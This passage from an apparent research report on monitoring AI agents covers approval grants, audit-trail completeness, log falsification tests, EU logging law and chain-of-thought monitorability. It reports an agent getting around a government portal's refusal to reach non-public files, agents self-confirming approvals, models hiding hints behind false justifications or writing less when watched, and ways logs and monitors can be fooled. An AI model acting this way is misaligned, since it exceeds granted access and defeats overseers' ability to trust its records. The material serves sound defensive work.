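The comparison with AgentSpec is less clear. Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into AgentSpec themselves, and they say AgentSpec's language can't express conditions on the tools' data, such as who owns an order. Qwen3-32B completed slightly more of the airline tasks with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%). Across the ordinary tasks, Qwen3-32B averaged 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a monitor.

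Some policies required the customer's explicit agreement. To record it, the researchers gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which the agent itself calls. The agent could therefore satisfy the rule by calling the tool without asking the customer.

### A confirmation is not a grant

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses an invented case to explain the problem. A firm promises that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent then emails a document to a press address. Its log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, under an employee's account. But the firm's authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no record of one for this email.

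The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before the agent sends anything. The grant must name the recipient and contain a fingerprint of the attachment, a short code that changes if the file does. If the server's records are complete, this email violated the policy. The employee may well have clicked "confirm", but the log doesn't show what they were confirming, and the agent's own software wrote the log.

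Zhao proves in general that no check of an agent's records can confirm that a person approved an action unless there is an independent record of the approval. Without one, the agent's records could be identical whether or not the person approved. Ferrando makes the same argument about traces that look the same to a monitor.

For the server controller, "Allow further removals? Yes" would be a poor grant even in an independent record. A better grant would be "Remove server E once, before 5:40, with no more than three others out of service". *Agenra* describes an approval of this kind, which covers one exact call and expires when the agent uses it. The agent needs a new approval if it edits the report after approval, or even if it generates an identical report again.

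If people have to approve every action separately, they may start clicking without reading. Zhao therefore allows a single grant to list several documents for one recipient. Even a precise grant can't prove that the person understood what they approved.

### Approvals that go stale

An approval can be genuine, match the action exactly and still be out of date. In an example from Bhadane and colleagues, an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so the claim now needs senior review.

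One solution is to store every fact the approval depended on and cancel the approval if any of them changes, even if the fact later changes back. The monitor checks once more immediately before payment, and no new information may enter the record between that check and the payment. The AWS outage of October 2025 began with a similar gap between check and action. The software checked that a plan was the newest before it started applying it, but did not check again afterwards.

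Bhadane and colleagues tested the idea on 42 scripted cases with no live agent. In 15 of them, a later change invalidated an approval. Their monitor identified all 15. It held 14 actions before they went out and compensated for the other, whose approval became invalid after the action had gone out. The system they compared it with caught none because it could not recheck approvals. They acknowledge that reapplying the current rules before payment would have caught many of the changes.

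Rechecking takes up people's time, raising the number of actions sent to a person for review from five to 14 out of 43. The team also has to specify which facts matter. In five extra cases full of irrelevant events, cancelling approvals after any change caused five needless cancellations, while cancelling them only when a relevant fact changed caused none. But if the team leaves out a fact that matters, a stale approval can remain in force.

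A monitor sometimes can't determine whether an approval is still valid. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes working out the controller's authority afresh at the moment of action, with three possible results: execute, deny, or halt when a necessary fact is missing or too uncertain. The paper reports no experiments, but separating halts from denials is useful because only a halt calls for more information. If the server monitor loses contact with the network, it can't determine whether two servers are out or three. It should try to establish the number before it allows another removal, although a broken server may stay in service in the meantime.

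### Written rules and judgements of intent

Written rules cover only the cases their writers anticipated. A user who asks an agent to tidy a project folder probably wants it to delete temporary files, but certainly not the only copy of a thesis. A rule that permits deletions in that folder allows both. A classifier, or a language model acting as a judge, can instead assess whether an action fits the request.

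Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with published results for other defences on AgentDojo, the benchmark for attacks hidden in material an agent reads. GPT-4o was the agent in each case:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% | None |
| ContrAgent's written rules | 11.1% | 71.8% | 0.16 ms |
| Classifier that looks for hidden instructions | 7.95% | 41.9% | About 50 ms |
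| Language model that removes tools the task doesn't need | 6.84% | 71.8% | About 500 ms |

The classifier stopped slightly more attacks than the rules but prevented the agent from completing many harmless tasks. The language model that removed unneeded tools did best overall. It also comes closest to judging what the user meant, since it must infer which tools the request calls for. These alternatives date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The benchmark's own recipient lists also helped ContrAgent again.

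Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no harmful tool call, such as those that only distracted the agent from its task. The other 18% led to calls whose arguments were all legitimate values, so the calls broke none of the rules.

Xiao and colleagues also tested ContrAgent on 571 recorded agent sessions. It found 87% of the unsafe sessions, and 97% of those it flagged were unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o as a judge. AgentAuditor, which gives a newer language model a memory of past cases, did better than ContrAgent's rules. The unsafe sessions that the rules missed depended more on meaning than on procedure.

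It therefore makes sense to use both rules and a model's judgement. Rules give the same answer every time, so they suit limits that someone can state exactly, such as three servers or $5,000. A model can help judge the rest, provided it can't override those limits.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent was taking part in an internal test, in which its task was to find information online about public spending on medicines. It viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the government believes that it saw no personal information.

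According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the portal initially refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent got around the restriction. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", but OpenAI's intentions don't determine whether the agent had authority. Only Services Australia, which runs the portal, was entitled to grant access to the portal's non-public files, and it hadn't.

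A list of permitted websites probably wouldn't have helped, since an agent researching Australian health spending has good reason to visit a government statistics site. The agent also visited three other sites, and Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said it had used those in the ordinary way, according to the Ukrainian news report *AI-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий портал Австралії та отримав доступ до закритих даних* (24tv.ua). A monitor that checked only which site the agent was using would have treated all four alike.

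The clearest warning was the site's refusal. A monitor could apply the rule "After a site denies the agent access to something, the agent needs a person's approval before trying another way to get it from that site". This rule is easy to write in temporal logic, but the monitor also has to recognize a refusal and tell a workaround from an ordinary retry. Websites often return errors for harmless reasons, so a monitor that treated every error as a refusal would raise many false alarms. It could reduce these by ignoring temporary faults and reacting only when a site denies permission.

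The breach took place on June 18. OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on August 11, while reviewing its models' activity for misaligned behaviour. It notified Services Australia on September 10, and attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts". Even a monitor that could only send alerts might have cut the time to discovery from weeks to minutes, but preventing the breach would have required a monitor that could block the agent's requests.

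## How is the completeness of an audit trail measured?

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing what its models had done weeks earlier. A review like that depends on the audit trail, which can fall short in several ways. It helps to ask four questions separately:

- Did every action leave a record?
- Does each record contain the fields a reviewer needs?
- Does the trail cover the process around the actions, such as retries, refusals and approvals?
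- Has anyone altered the records since?

An audit trail that does well on one of these questions may still do poorly on the others. For example, a log might list every database query an agent made but omit all the search terms, and a digital signature on the log wouldn't supply the missing terms.

### Counting actions and fields

Nian and colleagues define metrics for all four questions:

| Question | Metric | Definition |
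|---|---|---|
| Actions | Action coverage | Share of the relevant actions that have at least one recorded field |
| Fields | Record fidelity | Average share of the required fields present, among recorded actions |
| Process | Lifecycle phase coverage | Share of a run's phases that the trail reveals |
| Process | Gap burden | Total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time |
| Alteration | Integrity strength | A level from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed) |

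In the server example, the network recorded 11 changes and the controller logged ten of them, so action coverage is 10/11, or 91%. Nine of the 11 actions (82%) have both a log entry and a reason. Someone who had only the log would get better results:

| | Log alone | Log compared with the network's record |
|---|---|---|
| Actions recorded | 10 of 10 | 10 of 11 |
| Actions with a recorded reason | 9 of 10 | 9 of 11 |

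Coverage calculated from the log alone is always 100%, because the log supplies both the number of recorded actions and the total. The metric is meaningful only if the total comes from another source.

Record fidelity is a looser measure because it gives partial credit for incomplete entries. Suppose each entry should contain a time, an action, a server and a reason. Nine entries have all four fields and the entry for server D lacks a reason, so fidelity is (9 + 0.75) / 10 = 97.5%. The average makes the missing reason look minor, and it omits the removal of F because it covers only recorded actions. A team that needs a reason for every decision would do better to count complete records.

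The team also has to choose which fields the trail must include. Nian and colleagues require whatever is needed to reconstruct an action's outward effect, which may not include the reason for the action. Under the stricter standard in *EmbodiedGovBench*, a proposed benchmark for robots (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), the trail should show what happened, why, and on whose authority.

Action coverage also gives every action equal weight. Removing F took a fifth server out of service when the limit was three, so the one action missing from the log is the worst breach in the ten minutes. A trading program that hid only its unauthorized trades could still have 99.9% coverage. The metric measures accidental gaps better than deliberate ones, and it is more informative when a team calculates it separately for each type of action.

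### Retries, refusals and approvals

Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The trail contains both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent changed the text and tried again, and that a person approved the second version. A reviewer who doesn't know this can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the check.

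To calculate lifecycle phase coverage, the reviewer divides a run into stretches of consecutive steps in the same phase, such as "waiting for approval", and finds the percentage of stretches that the trail reveals. Gap burden is the total number of steps in the stretches it doesn't reveal. Two runs can both have 90% coverage even if one is missing a single step and the other is missing 1,000.

Either one is hard to measure, because an unrecorded phase looks the same as a phase that never happened. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary.

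*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) describes a system that uses such a marker. An AI agent proposes changes to a machine-learning program, and separate control software runs each trial and writes the log. The control software creates a marker before a trial starts and deletes it after logging the result. If the system crashes in between, the marker is still there at the next start, and the software won't begin another trial until the interrupted one has been logged as a failure.

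In a comparison over 50 trials, a loop that logged only successes omitted 43 trials, while Wong's log contained all 50. In another experiment, all 120 trials in one group failed, so a log of only successes would have contained no record of them.

The server controller could similarly log "about to remove F" before it acts and the result afterwards. A crash between the two would leave an unfinished entry for someone to investigate. This protects against accidents, but it doesn't help if the controller skips both entries.

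### When a field is missing

Nian and colleagues also prove that one missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check. If a rule depends on a field that no relevant record contains, nobody can tell from the trail whether the controller obeyed the rule. A larger log in the same format doesn't help, and later analysis can't recover a field that left no trace.

Suppose the server controller's log had no field for approvals. Whether the controller was allowed to remove E depends on whether a person had approved the removal, but the log entry would be the same either way. A reviewer should therefore report "undecidable" rather than a violation.

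The researchers acknowledge that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from their definition of "decidable". It is also a little too strong, because a missing field matters only when the verdict depends on it. Until 5:30 the controller never had more than three servers out, so it obeyed the limit whether or not anyone had approved more. But the result suggests a simple test before deployment, listing the fields each rule needs and checking that the log format includes them. Nian and colleagues call the share of rules that can be decided from the trail the structural policy decidability rate.

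They haven't yet calculated all these metrics for a single deployed system, and they give no guidance on what score is high enough.

### Two metrics from robotics

Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes a different way to measure whether a trail has gaps:

temporal continuity = 1 − (total length of gaps / length of the period)

A gap is an interval with no recorded decisions. This definition works for Temel's simulated warehouse robot, which makes a decision ten times a second, so any gap means a lost record. It works badly for a controller that acts only when needed.

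If any period of more than a minute without an entry counts as a gap, the ten-minute server log has a 4.5-minute gap, because it has no entries after 5:30. Its temporal continuity is therefore 55%. Logging the removal of F at 6:00 would have raised the score only to 60%, because the last four minutes would still count as a gap even though the controller had nothing to record in them.

Logging a heartbeat on every pass through the loop would fix most of this, but a single decision missing between two heartbeats would still not lower the measured completeness.

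Temel's other metric, decision reconstructability, scores a decision 1 if the log contains the action, the alternatives considered and the reason for the choice, and 0 otherwise. Every entry in the server log would score 0 because the log lists no alternatives. The metric checks only that the fields are present, so "Reason: routine" would meet the requirement for a reason. It doesn't test whether a recorded reason is true, which is harder to establish.

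Temel reports a reconstructability of 98.1% over 500 simulated decisions, but also states that 23 of the 500 were not fully reconstructable, which would give 95.4%. The higher figure may include partial credit, since one scenario scored 96.6% on 100 decisions, which is impossible if each decision scores either 0 or 1.

The lower figure is close to what the simulation was programmed to produce. Temel set it to cut off 2% of the reasons and to fail on 2.5% of the explanations of what would have changed the decision, which together should leave about 22 of 500 records incomplete. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how complete a real robot's records would be. The scores for competing methods are estimates, since Temel didn't run those methods.

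Both metrics use only what the robot logged, so neither could reveal an action like the removal of F.

### What a hash chain protects

Engineers commonly use hashes to check whether anyone has altered a log. A hash is a value computed from data, and it changes if the data change. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If someone later adds a reason to the entry for server D, that entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in the entry for server E.

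On Nian and colleagues' integrity scale, level 0 has no protection. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them. Level 2 adds hash chains, and level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. Each protection works only from the time it is applied, so a signature can't show that nobody changed the log before it was signed.

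Checking a hash chain does not reveal whether entries have been deleted from its end, because the first part of a valid chain is also a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains this weakness in describing a screening system for AI agents that design genetic material, which uses a hash chain for its own log. In the server log, someone could delete the last entry, which records the removal of E and therefore the breach of the limit, and the remaining nine entries would still verify. A person with full control of the log could also rewrite it from any point and recompute every later hash. To detect either change, someone else has to keep a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries.

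More elaborate methods still depend on trusting the log's operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, protects its logs with hashes but relies on AWS as the operator, so this protection doesn't help in a dispute with AWS. Public transparency logs, such as those for website certificates, let outsiders check that an entry is present, but they also rely on a designated operator or group of operators.

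### Why an intact log can be incomplete

All these methods protect entries that exist. Zhao proves that they can't show whether any are missing.

As with approvals, two different histories can leave the same records. In one, the server controller makes ten changes and logs all ten. In the other, it also removes F but still logs only the ten. The two logs are identical, including their hashes and signatures, and so are any copies of the hashes that the controller sends to an outside party. The log is complete only in the first case, but the records are the same in both, so the only safe answer is "undecidable".

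The proof assumes that the controller's side may omit actions from the log but never adds invented ones. The conclusion holds even under this assumption, which makes the log more reliable than it might otherwise be.

A claim about a controller is much easier to disprove than to support. One unapproved removal above the limit disproves the claim that the controller always respects the limit, as long as the record of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any violation, including one the controller didn't log. Financial auditors similarly distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). They test completeness by checking that each item in outside sources, such as confirmations from other companies, appears in the accounts.

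### The "Hearsay" experiment

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested hash chains on AI agents. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming agent, then made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced.

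All 28 false logs passed the hash chain check, but the researchers detected every one using a separate log they kept outside the harness, at the point where the harness exchanges messages with the model.

The hash chain was bound to fail because the harness computed the hashes from entries that were already false. It is more worrying that Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, and the other 13 had no append-only log. A language model made these assessments from the source code. A second model, from another company, agreed on 15 frameworks and gave the other partial credit.

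Logs also lose entries without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, requests a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the log was missing calls for this reason or because SWE-agent had rejected one of the arguments. SWE-agent never carried out these calls, so a metric that counted only completed actions would not detect the missing refusals and retries.

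Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record. The researchers altered 115 logs in one place each, by removing, changing or adding something, and gave the altered and original versions to separate readers:

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Original logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

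The researchers made these alterations hard to spot by revising them until a strong model could no longer pick out the altered version when it saw both side by side. Cruder changes would be easier to notice.

### Comparing two records in both directions

Reconciliation means matching the controller's log with an independent record, entry by entry. Checking the independent record against the log finds omissions, and checking the log against the independent record finds entries that someone invented or changed. In the server example, only the first check finds a discrepancy, which is that the log omits the removal of F.

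Dai and colleagues tested this on 84 runs, using matching rules they set before the runs began. The comparison detected 64 of 66 altered logs, including all 19 with an invented entry. It produced no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs, although a method with a false-alarm rate of 3.5% would have about a 5% chance of producing none.

In an earlier test with logs in five formats, the comparison caught 109 of 115 altered logs, but with the exceptions planned in advance it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals. Most of these false alarms occurred because the outside log contained what the harness sent to the model, which never includes the output of a run's last tool call. After the researchers extended the exceptions to cover this and similar cases, the comparison flagged only one original. A team that starts reconciling a new log format will probably get many false alarms until it extends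 its exceptions.

The matching also has to be one to one. The network recorded three removals of server A. If the controller's log contained a fourth, a rule that checked only whether the network had recorded a removal of A would accept it. Dai and colleagues had a model try to get invented entries past their rules. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence succeeded, and all 65 that used new text failed. They then changed the rules so that each item could match only once. This stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also flagged two of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

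Even a good comparison misses some things:

- An action can bypass both records. If the controller can shut down a machine directly, the network's record may not show that the controller was responsible.
- The network has no record of refusals. Only a record of the requests that reach the controller would show that one went unanswered.
- The independent record may not show who acted. In an example from Zhao, an email gateway shows four messages from an agent's account and the agent's signed log contains three. The agent may have sent the fourth, but so may a person who uses the same account. An engineer could likewise have removed F by hand.
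- Both records can repeat the same falsehood. In 11 runs, Dai and colleagues changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's log, so the log of messages contained the lie as well. A record of the programs that had run, with the code each returned on finishing, exposed all 11.
- Whoever operates the independent record might alter it. The model's provider can supply a third copy, and in this study the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the outside log exactly.

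The independent record may also have accidental gaps. If these gaps are unrelated to the gaps in the log, a team can estimate how many actions are missing from both records. Suppose the log contains 900 actions, the network's record contains 800, and 750 appear in both. The log has 750 of the network's 800 actions, or about 94%. If its 900 entries are also about 94% of all actions, the true total is about 960. The two records together contain 950 different actions, so about ten are missing from both. This method fails if the controller deliberately avoids both records, because the gaps are then related.

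A second record also takes up storage space. In Dai and colleagues' study, the outside log was 2.78 times the size of the logs it checked, though they calculate that 1.08 times would have been enough.

### What the law requires

The main legal duties to keep such logs come from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. *Article 12*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify new risks, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and oversee its operation. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws say otherwise.

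Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, changed the start dates in *Article 113*. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as machinery and medical devices. A failover system for an ordinary website would probably not count as high-risk under either annex.

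Article 12 sets no minimum for action coverage. As Zhao notes, it also doesn't specify which records would settle a claim about a system or who should write them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors fall short of Article 12's aims in high-risk work, because many serious failures arise from how people and AI systems delegate tasks, oversee each other and repair mistakes.

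Two standards are meant to fill in the details, and neither was final when last reported. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. It is a final draft, and Zhao reports that it had been at stage 50.20 since August 28, 2026. National bodies vote on the text at that stage. An earlier draft covered much of the process around an action. According to a summary in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), it called for logs of failed operations, retries, fallbacks, escalations and recovery steps, and it treated human interventions as a trigger for logging.

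The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one. *AI regulation, standards and reality* (Smith, 2026) explains that it also connects the international standard to the AI Act. The European standard matters more for compliance because, if the EU cites the finished version in its Official Journal, companies that follow it can presume that they meet the corresponding legal requirements. The draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for comment on May 28, 2026, and Zhao found it listed as "under approval" at the end of September. Publication is planned for May 30, 2027, about six months before the first duties begin, so a long delay would leave companies to interpret Article 12 without the standard.

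The draft counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event, which could cover a server that never returns to service. It also requires providers of systems that could cause irreversible harm to keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause, which may take far longer than six months.

The draft is weaker on completeness. It defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", but it defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning from logs the system itself generates. Zhao's proof applies to that arrangement. In the server example, a provider could reconstruct all ten logged decisions and still have no way to discover that F was removed.

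## Does a recorded rationale show why the decision was made?

An audit trail can list every decision with a reason for each, and the reasons can still be false. How far to trust a recorded rationale depends mostly on where it came from:

- A rule-based controller can log the rule that fired, which is the actual cause of the decision.
- For a learned controller, such as a neural network, a separate tool can compute an explanation afterwards.
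- A language model can write its reasons in ordinary words, before or after it acts.

A monitor can check whether a reason is present, whether it agrees with the inputs the controller had, and whether changing it would change the decision. Presence is the weakest check, because any stock phrase will pass it. The stronger checks depend on the kind of rationale:

| Rationale | Does it agree with the inputs? | Does changing it change the decision? |
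|---|---|---|
| Rule that fired | Apply the rule to the recorded readings | Change a reading and apply the rule again |
| Explanation of a learned controller | Compare the inputs it names with the recorded values | Change those inputs and rerun the same version of the network |
| Text from a language model | Compare its factual claims with the record | Change the facts or edit the text, then run the model many times |

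### Rules and learned controllers

Suppose the server controller removes any server that fails more than 10% of test requests and logs "failure rate 14%, limit 10%" for server B. The monitor can apply the rule to 14%, which should trigger a removal, and then to 6%, which shouldn't.

Even a logged rule can differ from the rule the controller used if a separate line of code writes the message. Someone might lower the real limit to 5% and forget to update the message. The monitor would detect the mismatch the first time the controller removed a server at 7%, because the logged rule wouldn't have fired. A logged rule can also be the true cause of a bad decision. In the AWS outage, for example, healthy machines were removed because their health checks failed.

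A neural network has no single rule to log. Explanation tools often vary its inputs, measure how the output changes, and report which inputs mattered most. The result approximates how the network behaves for inputs close to those that led to one decision.

One rerun may not be enough to test such an explanation. Suppose a network removes server B, which has a high failure rate and slow responses, and the tool gives the failure rate as the reason. The monitor reruns the network with a normal failure rate, and the network still removes B. The explanation may be false, or either problem may have been enough by itself. The monitor can find out by rerunning the network with only the response time corrected, and then with both corrected.

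Changing one input can also create a case the network has never encountered. If failing servers are nearly always slow, the network may respond strangely to a fast server that fails half its requests, and that response would be poor evidence of how it makes ordinary decisions.

### Hints that models leave out

Many language models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps match the reasoning the model actually used. Researchers can't easily read that internal reasoning, so they look for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour.

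In April 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether models' chains of thought mention the hints that change their answers, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes the experiment. The researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

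A monitor that relied on these texts to identify what influenced an answer would therefore have missed the hint most of the time. But the rest of a text can still be true when it omits the hint. A hint that the answer is C might lead a model to examine C first and find a sound argument for it. That argument would then be part of how the model reached its answer, even though the hint prompted it. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that hints can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test because they didn't mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

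Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and justify it with different reasoning each time. A monitor could test a controller for this by asking "Is server A less healthy than server B?" and then asking again with the names swapped. Two "yes" answers with different arguments would suggest that the controller was producing arguments to fit a "yes" answer. Models that reason at length before answering did better on such tests but were not entirely faithful.

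### Editing the reasoning

Another test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews an experiment on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after losing most of its reasoning, it probably didn't need that text to reach the answer.

Inserted mistakes are harder to interpret. If a researcher changes a model's reasoning to "14% is below the 10% limit" and the model still removes the server, it may have ignored the text or silently corrected the error. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites the objection that all these tests may measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally.

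Chance is a further problem, because a language model can answer differently each time it runs. Suppose it removes a server in 80% of runs when a certain fact is in the prompt and in 70% when it isn't. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need about 290 runs with the fact and 290 without it. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released a filtering method that makes such estimates more reliable when noise dominates individual cases. Hundreds of reruns are practical for an investigation or a test before deployment, but not for every decision a controller makes.

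### Useful without being complete

A monitor may need only enough information about a model's reasoning to predict one thing, such as whether the agent is about to exceed its authority, rather than a full account. Researchers call a text's usefulness for such predictions monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about influence, such as whether a hint affected the answer, from questions about process, such as whether the model used a certain theorem. A text can be useful for answering one kind of question but poor for the other. It can also describe every step accurately but omit the fact the monitor needs.

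OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, introduced 13 evaluations in 24 environments. It concludes that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = share of real cases flagged × share of harmless cases passed

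A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and passes 80% of harmless ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it passes no harmless cases.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) used six of these evaluations. In one, the researchers instructed models to give wrong answers. In another, they planted information about the user that could sway the model's advice. A separate monitor read the chain of thought without the final answer and had to predict what the model would do.

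Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked the logs of an older model, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the logs that contained a violation when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's report of the test doesn't explain the increase or state how many logs there were. The older model's justifications may have persuaded the monitor. Closely related models may also have similar blind spots.

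A team could guard against this by having one monitor judge the actions alone and another read the reasoning, and responding to an alarm from either. In AISI's simulation, this arrangement would have missed at most 19% of the violations, although it would probably have raised more false alarms. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. One is that the monitor catches the harm, so even candid reasoning doesn't help if the monitor reading it is weak.

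### Why newer models may be harder to monitor

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on November 10, examines how model design and training affect two abilities:

- The ability to solve problems without a chain of thought, which lets a model do more of its work where a monitor can't read it.
- Controllability, the ability to change the chain of thought on instruction, which a model could use to hide something.

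The first ability improves with some changes in architecture and as a model gets better at predicting text in its initial training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase controllability, and so can training on text that other models wrote. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also finds that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing.

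Models have quickly become better at altering their reasoning when instructed to. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the models it tested followed such instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and took this as good news. For GPT-6 Astra the figure was 60.9% on reasoning of moderate length, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra also sometimes wrote much less when it knew that someone was monitoring its reasoning.

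The practical importance of this is less clear. In some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability in 12 models depended on the task. A model can also become harder to monitor while behaving better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

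Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The method doesn't use a monitor during training, which matters because a model trained to satisfy a monitor may learn to hide things from it. However, a text can predict an action without explaining it, as "I will now remove server E" does when it gives no reason for the removal.

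Developers can also damage monitorability by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that poorly specified rewards reduce monitorability, and lists other suspected causes, such as letting the chain of thought leak into the grading of answers. Choosing a different model may help, since Инк reports that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor, but its longer reasoning takes more compute.

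*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring an agent's written reasoning alongside other safety methods, since it lets some misbehaviour through. That still seems right. A written plan to get around a restriction is good reason for the monitor to stop the agent and investigate, but the monitor still has to check what the agent does when the reason it writes is harmless.

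### Decision provenance

An auditor may care more about whether anything justified a decision than about what caused it. Suppose an engineer's approval for extra server removals expired yesterday, and a colleague issued a new one at 5:25 today. At 5:30 the controller removes server E and cites the expired approval. The controller had the authority to remove E, but the record links the removal to the wrong approval. If the new approval had not arrived, the controller might have removed E anyway.

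Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, uses the term decision provenance for a record of the current authority and accepted facts that governed an action. The record must separate these from documents that the agent merely retrieved. If *C* is the set of records the agent cites and *G* is the set that is in force and applies to the case, there are two requirements:

- Soundness: every record in *C* is also in *G*.
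- Completeness, when the decision needs all the governing records: every record in *G* is also in *C*.

In the server example, *C* contains only the old approval and *G* includes the new one, so the record fails both requirements. A monitor can detect this by looking up each cited approval and checking its dates and scope.

Salas built MATRIX, a system that links an AI agent's decisions and tasks to particular versions of policies and facts. When a policy changes, the system follows the links to find work that is now out of date. An earlier example is the truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle described in 1979. It recorded a justification for each belief and revised the belief when its assumptions changed.

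The main test used Phi-4, a small language model, on five invented scenarios with three runs each. The available records included drafts, expired waivers and exceptions meant for other cases. One version of the agent chose an action and cited records directly. In two others, the model first judged which records applied. One of these included that step every time, and the other only when the model had signalled that it needed authority.

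| Version | Runs with the expected action | Runs that cited a record that didn't govern |
|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Separate judgement when signalled | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Separate judgement every time | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

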